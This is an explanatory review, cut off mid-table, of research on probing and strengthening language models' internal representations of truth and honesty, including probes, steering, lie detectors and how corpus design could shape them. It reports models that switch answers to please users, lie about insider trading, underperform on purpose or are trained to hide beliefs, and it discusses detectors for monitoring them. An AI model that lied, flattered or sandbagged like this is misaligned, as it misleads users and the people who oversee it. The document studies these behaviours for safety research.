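# Designing Pretraining Data to Strengthen a Language Model's Internal Representations of Truth and Honesty

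## What it means for a model to represent truth or honesty, and how this is measured

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Large models learn from trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, with no labels showing which sentences are true. Yet the numbers a model computes internally while processing true sentences differ fairly regularly from those it computes for false ones. Most research on this signal measures it in models that are already trained. In newer work, researchers treat it as something developers might strengthen by choosing and arranging the training text. Whether this can work depends first on what the signal represents, and there are several possibilities.

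Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token of a very large corpus. The result is a base model, which can continue an encyclopaedia article or a flat-earth pamphlet equally well. Midtraining is a shorter stage in which the model does the same kind of prediction on selected text. Post-training turns the model into an assistant by training it to imitate example answers or by rewarding good ones. During pretraining and midtraining, developers shape the model mainly through the data mixture, which is the choice of what kinds of text the corpus contains, in what proportions and in what arrangement.

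### Activations, probes and steering

A model is a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector of numbers for every token. These vectors are the model's activations. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each vector holds 4,096 numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off such a vector. To build one for truth, researchers label a set of sentences true or false, run each through the model, record the activation at the last token in some chosen layer, and subtract the average activation of the whole set. They then fit a vector *w* of the same length. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, write the probe as

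p(true) = σ(*w* · *h*), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and *h* is the centred activation. The dot product can be any number, and σ turns it into a probability between 0 and 1. The vector *w* is the truth direction.

The simplest way to find *w* is to subtract the average activation of the false sentences from the average activation of the true ones. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) does this with sentences such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". For example, if a model's activations had two numbers instead of thousands, and the true training sentences averaged (1, 0.5) and the false ones (−1, −0.5), then *w* would be (2, 1). If the Tokyo sentence had the activation (0.9, 0.2), it would score 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.0, which σ converts to a probability of about 0.88, so the probe would class it as true. If the Denver sentence had the activation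 (−1.1, 0.4), it would score −1.8, a probability of about 0.14, and the probe would class it as false.

Researchers usually grade probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true sentence above a random false one. A value of 1 means the probe separates true from false perfectly, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means it ranks every pair backwards.

Researchers can also use a direction to steer a model, by adding it to the activations while the model runs and checking whether the output changes. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B false translations from Spanish, each followed by "This statement is:", and added a truth direction to the activations over the sentence. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. A difference-of-averages direction, computed from sentences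 about cities and their negations, scored 0.85. Logistic regression, the standard fitting method, produced a direction from the same sentences that scored only 0.33, although the two directions classified the translations about equally well.

### Truth, plausibility, belief and honesty

Four properties of a sentence are easy to confuse because they usually occur together: the sentence is true, it sounds true, the model represents it as true, and the model's output matches what it represents as true.

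A sentence is plausible if its words tend to follow one another in text, but its truth depends only on the world, so plausibility and truth can conflict. For example, LLaMA-2-70B rates France as the most probable country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark found that the correlation between a sentence's truth and the probability the model gives it was 0.85 for plain city sentences and −0.63 for negated ones. They also trained a probe on likely and unlikely endings of non-factual text. It classified true and false sentences well where plausibility and truth coincide but worse than chance where they conflict, so the truth directions must represent more than plausibility. Their experiments could not separate truth from common belief, because all the sentences were uncontroversial. That is a problem for anyone designing a corpus, which is largely a record of what people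 commonly believe.

Researchers disagree about what it means for a model to believe something. *Are language models rational?* (2024) counts an internal state as a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness, so that being false is enough to make it defective. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for a belief-like representation: roughly, it should be accurate about what the model can be expected to know, coherent across related sentences, uniform across topics, and used by the model when it produces text. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, prefer a behavioural test, under which a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as an agent with that belief predicts what it does. Experiments mostly use a weaker definition, that a model believes what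 it says consistently when nothing in the prompt gives it a reason to say otherwise.

Honesty is agreement between what a model says and what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) scores it separately from accuracy, which is agreement between the model's beliefs and the facts. In its results, larger models were more accurate but not more honest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes the reverse case, a football referee whose call is honest but not truthful because the referee wrongly believes in a bribe and so disregards the linesman's reports.

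A probe trained on true and false sentences can at best detect what the model believes. Although its labels record what is actually true, its input is the model's activations, which contain no information about facts the model never learned. In practice, the probe detects belief together with whatever else correlated with truth in its training sentences. It does not detect honesty, because a model can represent a sentence it reads, such as "Denver is in Vietnam", as false without lying. To measure honesty, researchers must apply the probe to text the model itself writes, and must know independently what the model believes.

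### What probes have found

Early evidence came from Marks and Tegmark's plots of LLaMA-2-13B and 70B activations along the two directions of greatest variation, in which true and false sentences formed separate clusters. Negation complicated this result. Levinstein and Herrmann had already shown that earlier probes failed on sentences containing "not", and in the 13B model, the direction separating true from false un-negated sentences about cities was roughly perpendicular to the direction for their negations.

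Poulis and colleagues have since traced the failure through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on affirmative sentences about cities classifies such sentences nearly perfectly from layer 4 onwards. Between layers 4 and 10, its AUROC on the negated versions is close to 0, so it classifies true negations as false and false ones as true. In these layers, a direction that flips whenever "not" appears explains about 0.38 of the variance related to truth, compared with 0.1 for a direction that "not" doesn't affect. Each explains about a third at layer 12, and the unaffected direction explains more in deeper layers. An early-layer probe therefore probably detects something like the association between Paris and France. Truth directions emerge in later layers when the model must count or do arithmetic to judge a sentence.

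Truth probes handle negation better in more capable models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that probes trained on plain sentences failed on negated ones in all six topics for Llama-2-7B and succeeded in all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, though any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success. The position of a lie in a conversation also affects how well probes work. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) found that probes trained on single statements worked on short conversations that ended in a lie, but worked poorly when some small talk followed the lie.

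To test whether a probe with thousands of parameters could find a "truth direction" even in an untrained model, Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones and trained four kinds of probe on sentences about animals. AUROC on unseen sentences was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four probes with the pretrained weights. This establishes that the signal comes from training, which is the premise of any attempt to strengthen it through data. The test does not show which data matter because, like the other probe studies here, it takes the pretraining corpus as given. It also covers only one model, one layer and one topic, and cannot distinguish truth from another learned feature that accompanies it.

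### The truthfulness spectrum

By 2025, some papers claimed that models have one general truth direction, while others claimed that they have many unrelated ones. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that both claims are right, because the same activations contain truth directions at every level of generality.

Ying and colleagues compared five kinds of truth: definitional (a triangle has three sides), empirical (Paris is the capital of France), logical (99 is less than 100), fictional (Peter Pan can fly) and ethical (judgements of everyday conduct). They added two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked Llama-3.3-70B a multiple-choice science question, recorded its answer, then asked again with a biography in which the user claims expertise and favours one of the options. Abandoning its original answer for the user's counts as a lie.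 The honest controls are cases where the user favours the model's original answer and the model keeps it. The model switched to the user's answer 8.5% of the time. For expectation-inverted lying, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then violates the user's expectations, so it is counted as the lie. They also used existing tests in which models lie about insider trading, underperform on purpose, or play a deceptive role.

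Every probe scored above 0.95 within its own domain. A probe trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four, and on some of the existing tests. But the same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. A single probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, so a general direction exists, but training on one domain fails to find it.

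The geometry of the probes accounts for this pattern. The ordinary measure of similarity between two directions, the cosine of the angle between them, treats all 8,192 dimensions of the activations alike, though the data vary appreciably in fewer than a hundred. Ying and colleagues weight the dimensions by Σ, the covariance of the test data:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = *a*ᵀΣ*b* / √(*a*ᵀΣ*a* · *b*ᵀΣ*b*)

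This quantity explains 98% of the variation in how well a probe from one domain works in another, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. The close fit is less surprising than it looks, because on centred data the formula is the correlation between the scores that two probes give to the same sentences, and a probe whose scores closely match those of a good probe will also be good. Computing the quantity requires a probe already trained on the target domain, so it can explain transfer after the fact but cannot predict how well a detector will work on a kind of lie for which no examples have been collected.

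The comparison of base and post-trained models matters most for designing training data. In the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying. In the post-trained versions, they reached 0.62 and 0.59. Post-training had moved the representation of sycophantic lying away from those of other kinds of falsehood. In two pairs of Alibaba's Qwen models, the shift appeared only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily, so its measured size depends partly on how the probe is fitted. If the shift is real, post-training can partly undo what pretraining achieves, and a measurement on a base model is weak evidence about the assistant people end up using.

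When used to steer Llama-8B on 1,024 factual questions, most domain-specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one (by 0.05 on average, in log-probability), while the general direction decreased it by 0.07. These effects are small, but the general direction was among the worst for steering even though it detected truth across the widest range of domains.

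### Why it is hard to establish that a model is lying

In most of this literature, a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false. To label a model's statement as a lie, researchers need to know what the model believes, which they generally infer from what it says elsewhere. Liars' Bench, a widely used collection of honest and lying replies, is typical. In the portion that *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses to train detectors, a reply counts as a lie if the model was prompted to deceive and answered wrongly on a statement it otherwise gets right.

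Smith and colleagues raise three objections to labels of this kind. First, the falsehood may be a reflex. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is not necessarily trying to make Alice believe anything. Second, the falsehood may be fiction. When they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a MASK scenario about a guard reporting to the President, its reply included stage directions ("My voice is steady and firm"), which suggests a writing exercise more than a deception. Third, the prompt may have changed the model's belief. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, it kept to the claim under most questioning, and Smith and colleagues think this is better described as a changed belief about its identity than as lying.

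Training a model to say false things does not ensure that it is lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that a model fine-tuned to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. So they built 13 models of their own, whose written reasoning states a belief that their answers deny. One reasons that the user is female, uses feminine endings when it translates the user's sentence into French, and then denies knowing the user's gender. Three detectors based on activations or token probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that a prompt had requested, but only 0.50 (chance) to 0.65 on the trained liars. A second model that read the reasoning scored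 0.82, but the test cases had been chosen for having readable reasoning. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this testing is circular, because verifying a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection. Detectors can therefore be tested only on lies that some method can already catch.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, deal with role-play by stipulation. They define lying relative to the "default belief", what the ordinary assistant says consistently when it has no incentive to lie, so that a model playing a flat-earther lies whenever it says the Earth is flat. They then looked for what earlier probes had really learned. In one test the right answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeys it: asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model gives "(13)" or "[11]". On Llama 3.3 70B every earlier probe but one scored below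 chance, most of them under 0.2, and the exception ranked answers backwards on other tests. The probes had largely learned compliance. A new probe, whose training data included correct answers that disobeyed instructions, scored 0.976 at telling true from false answers under the same flat-earther-style prompts.

Von Klinski and colleagues label honesty differently from Ying and colleagues, whose dataset includes expectation-inverted data. If a prompt asks for a falsehood and the model states a truth, Ying and colleagues label the truth a lie, while von Klinski and colleagues label it honest. Neither rule is mistaken, but a score for "honesty" means little unless the reader knows which rule produced it. A new data mixture that raises such a score may have made the model more honest, made it more obedient, or only made its internal representations easier to read.

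### What "stronger" can mean, and why anyone wants it

A representation of truth can be stronger in four senses, and gaining one does not guarantee the others.

*Separation* is how far apart true and false statements lie along a direction, usually measured by AUROC within one domain. For simple facts in large models, separation is already near its maximum, so better data can help mainly in small models and on harder questions. *Transfer* is how well a direction found on some topics and kinds of lie works on others. Transfer to sycophantic lying, for example, is still poor. *Entanglement* is how far the direction overlaps with directions for other concepts, such as plausibility, negation or compliance. A stronger representation has less entanglement. *Causal effect* is how much the model's output depends on the direction, which researchers test by steering.

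The most immediate reason to strengthen a model's representations of truth and honesty is monitoring. A developer could run a probe while a model works and flag statements that the model represents as false. This requires separation and transfer, as well as low entanglement so that the probe doesn't flag every disobeyed instruction. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that detectors add useful evidence to an audit, from a strong hope, that they support claims such as 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a given goal. They judge the strong hope to be well beyond current methods.

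Developers might also steer a model towards truthful answers, which requires a direction that causally affects the model's output and has few side effects on other concepts. The third aim is honest behaviour without any intervention, where the model uses its own representation of truth when generating text. This would be the most valuable result, but probe scores are the weakest evidence for it, because separating truth from falsehood more cleanly makes a model better equipped both to tell the truth and to lie.

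## Theory: why predicting text can teach a model to track truth

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token, whether or not the resulting sentence is true. After "It's well known that the moon landing was a", the best prediction may well be "hoax". So it is not obvious why a model should learn to represent the difference between true and false statements.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives the most explicit answer so far. It proposes the Truth Co-occurrence Hypothesis, that in natural text true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones. If this is right, a model that reads that the moon landing was faked, and recognises the claim as false, can raise the probability that the sentence continues "and that the Earth is flat". Tracking whether a text has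 been true so far helps the model predict what follows, so training favours models that do it. The idea is close to the persona hypothesis, in which a model infers from a text what kind of author wrote it, but the Truth Co-occurrence Hypothesis doesn't require true and false text to differ in style.

### A world of four tokens

To test whether this incentive is enough on its own, Ravfogel and colleagues invented a language in which truth is the only connection between one statement and the next. Every text has four tokens (subject, attribute, subject, attribute), such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Each subject *x* has exactly one correct attribute, *g*(*x*), so *g*(France) = Paris.

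Before producing a text, the generator sets the hidden truth bit, T, by tossing a biased coin. With probability ρ (rho), T is 1 and both attributes are correct. Otherwise T is 0, and the generator draws both attributes at random from the whole list, which might give "France Lima Japan Oslo". T never appears in the text, so a model can infer it only by checking the first attribute against what it has memorised.

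We can calculate exactly how much knowing T reduces a model's loss. The loss on a token is log₂(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a model has memorised every fact, has read "France Paris Japan" or "France Lima Japan", and must predict the last token from a long list of *A* possible attributes.

If the model knows T, it has no loss on true texts, because it predicts Tokyo with certainty. On false texts every attribute is equally likely, so it loses log₂ *A* bits. Its average loss is

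L(T known) = (1 − ρ) log₂ *A*.

If the model ignores T, the best it can do is give Tokyo a probability of about ρ and spread the remaining 1 − ρ evenly over the list. It then loses log₂(1/ρ) bits on true texts and log₂ *A* + log₂(1/(1 − ρ)) bits on false ones, for an average of

L(T ignored) = ρ log₂(1/ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂(1/(1 − ρ)) + (1 − ρ) log₂ *A*.

The terms containing *A* cancel when one loss is subtracted from the other:

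L(T ignored) − L(T known) = ρ log₂(1/ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂(1/(1 − ρ)) = H₂(ρ).

H₂(ρ) is the binary entropy of ρ, which measures how uncertain the coin toss is. When half the texts are true, knowing T saves 1 bit on the last token. At ρ = 0.9 it saves 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. The saving falls to about 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99 and to zero when every text is true.

The model can infer T almost perfectly from the first statement. With 512 attributes, a random draw has only a 1 in 512 chance of being correct, so a correct first attribute nearly always means that T is 1, and a wrong one always means that T is 0. Inferring T helps the model predict the second statement only because both statements depend on the same coin toss. If the generator tossed a separate coin for each statement, knowing that the first was false would not help, whatever the value of ρ.

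### How a one-layer transformer computes the signal

Almost all language models are transformers, and Ravfogel and colleagues studied the smallest transformer that could do this task. Each token enters as a vector. An attention step transforms the vectors with a matrix *W*, the only learned part of the model, and gives each position an average of the transformed vectors up to that point. A normalisation step then rescales the result to a fixed length. The model computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities.

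To make *W* readable, Ravfogel and colleagues gave every token two coordinates of its own, one that marks it as input and one that scores it as a prediction. In a model trained on 20 subjects with ρ = 0.8, *W* had learned to do the following:

1. *Recall.* When the model reads "France", *W* adds to the prediction score of Paris, the expected attribute, and subtracts from the input coordinate of France.
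2. *Compare.* When the model reads an attribute, *W* does the reverse. It subtracts from the prediction score of that attribute and adds to the input coordinate of the subject it belongs to. If the attribute is Paris, the additions and subtractions cancel. If it is Lima, nothing cancels, and the vector keeps four extra components, for France, Peru, Paris and Lima.
3. *Normalise.* The vector is now longer after a false statement than after a true one. Rescaling both to the same length shrinks everything else in the false one.

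For example, suppose all four of these additions and subtractions have size 1. At the attribute's position, the vector contains the attribute's own input coordinate and a marker for the position, each of size 1. After "France Paris" it contains nothing else, so its length is √2. After "France Lima" it also contains the four extra components, each halved because attention averages over two tokens, so its length is √(2 + 4 × ¼) = √3. Normalisation divides the vector by its length, so the position marker becomes 1/√2 = 0.71 after the true statement and 1/√3 = 0.58 after the false one. A linear probe that reads only this coordinate, with a threshold of 0.64, classifies every statement correctly.

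No linear probe could separate the true statements from the false ones before normalisation, when each vector is the sum of a part that depends on the subject and a part that depends on the attribute. The vectors for "France Paris" and "Peru Lima" therefore have the same sum as those for "France Lima" and "Peru Paris". Any linear probe gives the two true statements the same combined score as the two false ones, so it can't put both true statements above a threshold and both false ones below it.

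The difference in length also changes the model's next prediction. When the model reads "Japan", it recalls Tokyo. If the first statement was true, Paris has already cancelled out and the vector is short, so normalisation enlarges Tokyo's score and the model gives Tokyo a high probability. If the first statement was false, the longer vector reduces Tokyo's score, and Paris still has a score equal to Tokyo's. The model then spreads its probability more widely, as it should when the next attribute is random.

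Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a matrix with this structure produces both the linear separation and the sharper prediction. They also prove that a simplified version of the model can learn this structure in three steps of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss. The first two steps train the model to predict an attribute from its subject, which creates the recall. The third trains it to predict the last token, which adds the comparison. The recall has to come first because the comparison depends on it.

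### What happens when everything is trainable

The proofs assume that much of the model is fixed, so Ravfogel and colleagues also trained one-layer models in which the token vectors and the attention pattern were learned too. They used 512 subjects and 512 attributes, with ρ = 0.99. Within about 1,000 batches of 128 texts, the models had memorised the facts and completed over 99% of true texts correctly. But they did not attend to T, and they predicted the correct last attribute with near certainty even when the first attribute was wrong.

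The change came abruptly after about 7,500 batches, when the model had trained on about a million texts, roughly 10,000 of them false. A linear probe could now detect whether the first statement was true, and at about the same time the model became less confident after false statements. As the theory predicts, probes could separate true and false texts only after the normalisation step. In four of five training runs with three-layer models, the model learned a slightly different solution. It computed whether the first statement was true at that statement's attribute, then copied the result to the next subject.

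Raising ρ delayed the signal, as expected given the smaller benefit. The signal still appeared when only one text in a thousand was false, but never when every text was true. The simplified model, by contrast, develops the circuit even at ρ = 1 because its attention is fixed and always includes the earlier statement. When every text is true, a model that learns its attention comes to attend only to the current subject, because the earlier statement adds only noise to the prediction, and this leaves the model unable to detect a falsehood.

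These experiments vary the share of true texts, but the two statements in a text are always either both true or both false. They show that very little falsehood is enough when it is perfectly grouped in this way, but they don't show how well it must be grouped.

Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the test in English with CounterFact, a collection of simple factual sentences about, for example, where people work or which languages they speak. They made false versions by swapping in another attribute of the same kind, then joined sentences in pairs that were either both true or both false, again with ρ = 0.99. Small transformers of two, five and nine layers, which included the components missing from the toy model, also memorised the facts quickly, then developed a truth direction and became less certain after false sentences. By the end of training, the last layer separated true from false almost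 perfectly. Each model saw only one kind of fact, so the experiment couldn't test whether a direction learned from one kind works on another.

### Signs of the same process in large models

Two further tests used models that other organisations had pretrained on ordinary text. Ravfogel and colleagues placed true or false sentences before a CounterFact sentence about the language someone speaks, then measured the probability that Llama 3 8B assigned to the right answer. The probability was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones, equivalent to a fall from 60% to 13%. Steering the model with a difference-of-averages truth direction at layer 11 tended to raise the probability of the right answer, even after false sentences, so the truth direction has some effect on the prediction.

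The hypothesis predicts this result, but so do other explanations. Language models continue almost any pattern in a prompt, including a run of wrong answers. The test shows that Llama behaves as if falsehoods cluster, but not that it learned to do so from clustered falsehoods in its training data.

To study training, Ravfogel and colleagues tested copies of Pythia-6.9B that its developer, EleutherAI, saved throughout pretraining and published. They gave each copy groups of four factual statements in which the first three were either all true or all false. The table shows some of their measurements. "Added uncertainty" is how much more spread out the model's prediction is (in entropy) after a false context than after a true one.

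| Training step | Correct completions | Probe AUROC | Added uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The truth signal and the recall of facts grow together here, without the toy model's long gap between them. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the phases overlap because new facts keep appearing during real pretraining. They also found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. The measurements therefore support the proposed reason for tracking truth more than the proposed mechanism. A large model may well track truth because doing so improves its predictions, but it probably computes the signal differently from the toy model.

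### Do falsehoods cluster in real text?

The incentive exists only if falsehoods cluster in training text. To show that they do, Ravfogel and colleagues used *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of 112,276 events mentioned in documents, each labeled by whether it happened. They kept the 71,274 mentions in its training portion that had a definite label, which came from 2,913 documents, and called those labeled as not having happened "certain-false".

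Certain-false mentions made up 2.09% of the total. If they were scattered at random, two mentions from the same document would both be certain-false with probability 0.0209², or about 0.00044. The observed probability was 0.0009, about twice as high. The share of certain-false mentions also varied 23% more between documents than expected by chance. In a statistical test, the probability of so strong an association arising by chance was about 9 × 10⁻⁴⁹.

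The negative label means that, according to the document, an event certainly did not happen, so it does not mark false statements. Li and colleagues told their annotators to judge each event from the text alone. In one of their examples, a driver braked "but was unable to stop in time". The event "stop" receives the negative label, though nothing suggests that the sentence is false. An accurate account of a failed rescue could contain several events with this label.

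In *MAVEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) built the underlying collection from the opening sections of English Wikipedia articles, a third of them about military conflicts. Ravfogel and colleagues incorrectly describe these documents as news articles. The annotation rules also produce some of the clustering. If an event certainly did not happen, one rule gives the same label to the events listed as its preconditions, which come from the same document. The analysis shows that events that did not happen cluster in Wikipedia articles, but it is not evidence that false statements cluster there or anywhere else.

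Even if the label did mark falsehoods, clustering this weak would provide little incentive to track them. With 2% falsehood and perfect correlation, the entropy formula gives a reduction of about 0.15 bits. In the MAVEN-FACT figures, if one mention is certain-false, the chance that another is also certain-false rises from about 2% to 4%. That gives a reduction of about 0.0003 bits, some 500 times smaller. A model could gain more by pooling evidence from many statements in a long document, but still far less than the models in the experiments could.

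Datasets of fact-checked claims provide more direct but mixed evidence. The *Monant Medical Misinformation Dataset* (2022) matches 35,000 medical articles to claims that fact-checkers have assessed. Of these articles, 21% contain only true claims, 22% only false ones and 3% both, while the rest have no claim of known status. The small share of mixed articles is weaker evidence of clustering than it looks, because the dataset has only about 1.5 matches per article, and an article with a single match can't be mixed. In *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (2024), which covers 1,448 claims in 572 tweets, refuted claims very rarely appeared together in a tweet and more often appeared beside supported or unverifiable ones. This is only weak evidence against clustering, since refuted pairs would also be rare if there were few refuted claims overall.

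The case is stronger for whole websites. In *Anatomy of an online misinformation network* (2018), reviewers checked a random sample of 50 articles from sites that fact-checkers had flagged and could verify only 27% of the claims. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google, 2015) estimated the factual accuracy of 5.6 million websites, using 2.8 billion facts that software had extracted from web pages. About half the sites scored above 0.8. All 15 of the gossip sites examined fell in the bottom half, and forums often scored low too. The scores rely partly on agreement between sites, so they reflect both a site's accuracy and how well it matches what other sites state.

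Differences in accuracy between sites are enough to produce some correlation within documents, because each document comes from one site. Suppose half of all documents came from sites where 5% of statements are false, and half from sites where 30% are. Two statements from the same document would then both be false 4.6% of the time, compared with 3.1% for statements from unrelated documents. This makes the hypothesis plausible for the web as a whole. But nobody has yet measured how strongly falsehoods cluster in a pretraining corpus, and the correlation is probably much weaker than in the experiments. If so, corpus designers have a good deal of room to strengthen it.

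### What the theory predicts for corpus design

If the theory applies to full-sized models, a corpus must contain some false statements for a model to learn to track truth. If every statement were true, telling true from false wouldn't help the model predict text. Developers probably don't need to add false statements, because one false text in a thousand was enough in the toy world and a filtered web corpus is likely to contain more than that. Although the saving is largest when half the corpus is false, the formula doesn't justify that proportion, because it omits everything else the model would learn from so much false text. Just as a model may need false examples to learn to track truth, some developers keep toxic text in the corpus so that a model learns to recognise it.

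The theory also implies that the reliability of statements must be correlated within each document, which is the condition developers can most easily change. They could group similarly reliable statements into the same documents without adding or removing any. If the same falsehoods were instead scattered at random through accurate documents, tracking truth would not help the model predict text, and each statement would be less useful for predicting the next.

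Labelling documents by source has a less certain effect. A label that reveals whether a document is reliable gives the model the hidden bit directly. The model can then improve its predictions by reading the label, and might learn to do that instead of comparing statements with what it knows. The same is true of any cue in style or layout that reveals an unreliable source. Ravfogel and colleagues deliberately removed such cues from their artificial language, so their experiments can't show whether a model learns to rely on the cues or on its own knowledge when both are available.

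Finally, a false statement can warn the model that a text is unreliable only if the model already recalls the correct answer, so falsehoods about obscure subjects should contribute little. The experiments mixed true and false text from the beginning of training, and the models still learned the facts first. The experiments therefore didn't test whether developers should put unreliable text late in training.

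All these predictions depend on the toy world's simplifications, the most important of which is that "true" means frequent. The model memorises whichever attribute most often follows a subject and treats any other as false. This works well when errors are scattered. If 40% of documents give the right answer and the other 60% are spread evenly over 500 wrong ones, each wrong answer appears in only 0.12% of documents, so the model memorises the right one. But if the 60% all repeat the same misconception, the model memorises the misconception, and the circuit flags the truth as an error. Real errors are often repeated in this way. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) found that small models can come to favour correct answers over random errors, but mostly not over errors that follow one consistent rule.

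The theory also covers only one kind of fact at a time. It explains how a model could learn a direction for capitals, or for places of work, but not why directions found on one kind of truth often work on others, as Ying and colleagues observed. A shared direction would help a model predict text if authors who are wrong about geography also tend to be wrong about medicine, but neither the proofs nor the experiments cover this case.

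The circuit also represents something narrower than truth in general. In the toy world, it represents whether the current text can be trusted. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes something similar in Google's Gemma, after researchers fed it pre-written conversations involving role-play. The model's truth direction still worked on general factual questions, but it reversed on questions about the subject of the conversation, ranking the correct answers as the false ones.

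The circuit develops because it helps the model predict both true and false text. When it detects a falsehood, it makes the correct answer less likely to come next. Developers who strengthen the signal through the corpus to make a model more honest could therefore get a better probe, but also a base model that is more likely to continue unreliable text with further errors.

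## Small models trained from scratch on designed corpora

Researchers can find out which features of a corpus lead a model to separate truth from falsehood by building corpora that differ in a chosen feature and training a new model on each. Web text is poorly suited to this because nobody knows how much of it is false or where the falsehoods are. Arithmetic and algebra are easier to control because researchers can generate millions of equations with a program and decide which ones are wrong, how they are wrong, and whom they are attributed to.

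In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) used arithmetic to vary how errors were grouped by author, and measured both the models' activations and their answers. Krestnikov varied whether the errors in worked solutions followed a consistent rule, and measured only the models' answers.

### The persona hypothesis

Joshi and colleagues assume that no author on the web is right about everything. A model could learn that the US Centers for Disease Control writes accurately about vaccines, and that some other source writes accurately about the climate, without connecting the two. It could then predict what each source would write but would have no general representation of truth. According to the persona hypothesis, a model can make the connection because truthful authors share other traits, such as a formal style or agreement on certain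 facts. A persona is a cluster of authors with such shared traits.

Formally, a persona λ determines a distribution p(θ | λ) over authors. Each author θ has particular beliefs and a particular style, and writes a text *x* drawn from p(*x* | θ). The model is given only *x*, from which it can infer the author's traits and the persona, and then predict what the same author would write on another subject.

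The persona hypothesis is that language models make this inference and represent the persona in their activations, and that they can do so only if the truthful authors in the training data share features. The natural test is to remove those shared features, which the Truth Co-occurrence Hypothesis of Ravfogel and colleagues does not require.

### Truthful and untruthful authors in arithmetic

Joshi and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on an arithmetic corpus in which every line contains an author's name and an equation, such as "A | 57 op 26 = 11". Each operator has two definitions, and they arbitrarily call one of them true. For example, the true version of one operator gives the first two digits of 2*x*, so 57 and 26 give 11 (from 114). The false version adds the last digit of *x* + *y* to the first two digits of *y*, which gives 3 + 26 = 29. An author who is truthful about an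 operator uses its true version at least 80% of the time, and an untruthful one uses it at most 20% of the time.

Joshi and colleagues ran a probing experiment on corpora with four authors and between 8 and 20 operators. In one corpus, authors A and B were truthful about every operator, and C and D about none, so the truthful authors formed a persona. In the other, each author was truthful about a different set of operators, with no overlap. The researchers then fitted linear probes to the activation at the equals sign, before the model had produced an answer, to predict whether the answer would be true. They trained each probe on half of the operators and tested it on the other half. The probes scored higher on the corpus with a persona, whatever the number of operators, and their scores on it varied less.

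This result is weaker than it looks because the author's name is in the input. If the activation at the equals sign encodes which author is writing, a probe can learn that A and B are truthful and C and D are not. The probe will then work on any operator, even if the model itself has not grouped the authors.

The transfer experiment avoids this problem by testing the model on authors whose use of one operator was left out of training. Authors A, B and C appear in training with all four operators, while D, E, F and G appear with only three. D is untruthful about all three, G is truthful about all three, and E and F are in between. The experiment measures which version of the fourth operator the model uses when it completes an equation by D, E, F or G.

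When A and B were truthful about everything and C about nothing, the model mostly gave true answers for G and false ones for D. These results varied little across ten repetitions with different operator definitions. When A, B and C were each truthful about only two operators, with little overlap, the results showed no clear pattern, and the model mostly gave false answers for G, the most truthful of the four. The training author most similar to G agreed with G on two operators but used the false version of the fourth operator, and the model apparently did the same for G. A model can therefore infer an author's reliability on a new subject, but only if the other authors it has learned from are consistently reliable or unreliable across subjects.

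Joshi and colleagues also tested how the model in the persona setting arrives at its answers. They trained probes to predict both the true and the false answer to the fourth operator from the activation at the equals sign, whichever author was writing. They also trained control probes to predict the answer to an unrelated operator. The table gives the accuracies of all the probes.

| Probe target | D (least truthful) | E | F | G (most truthful) |
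|---|---|---|---|---|
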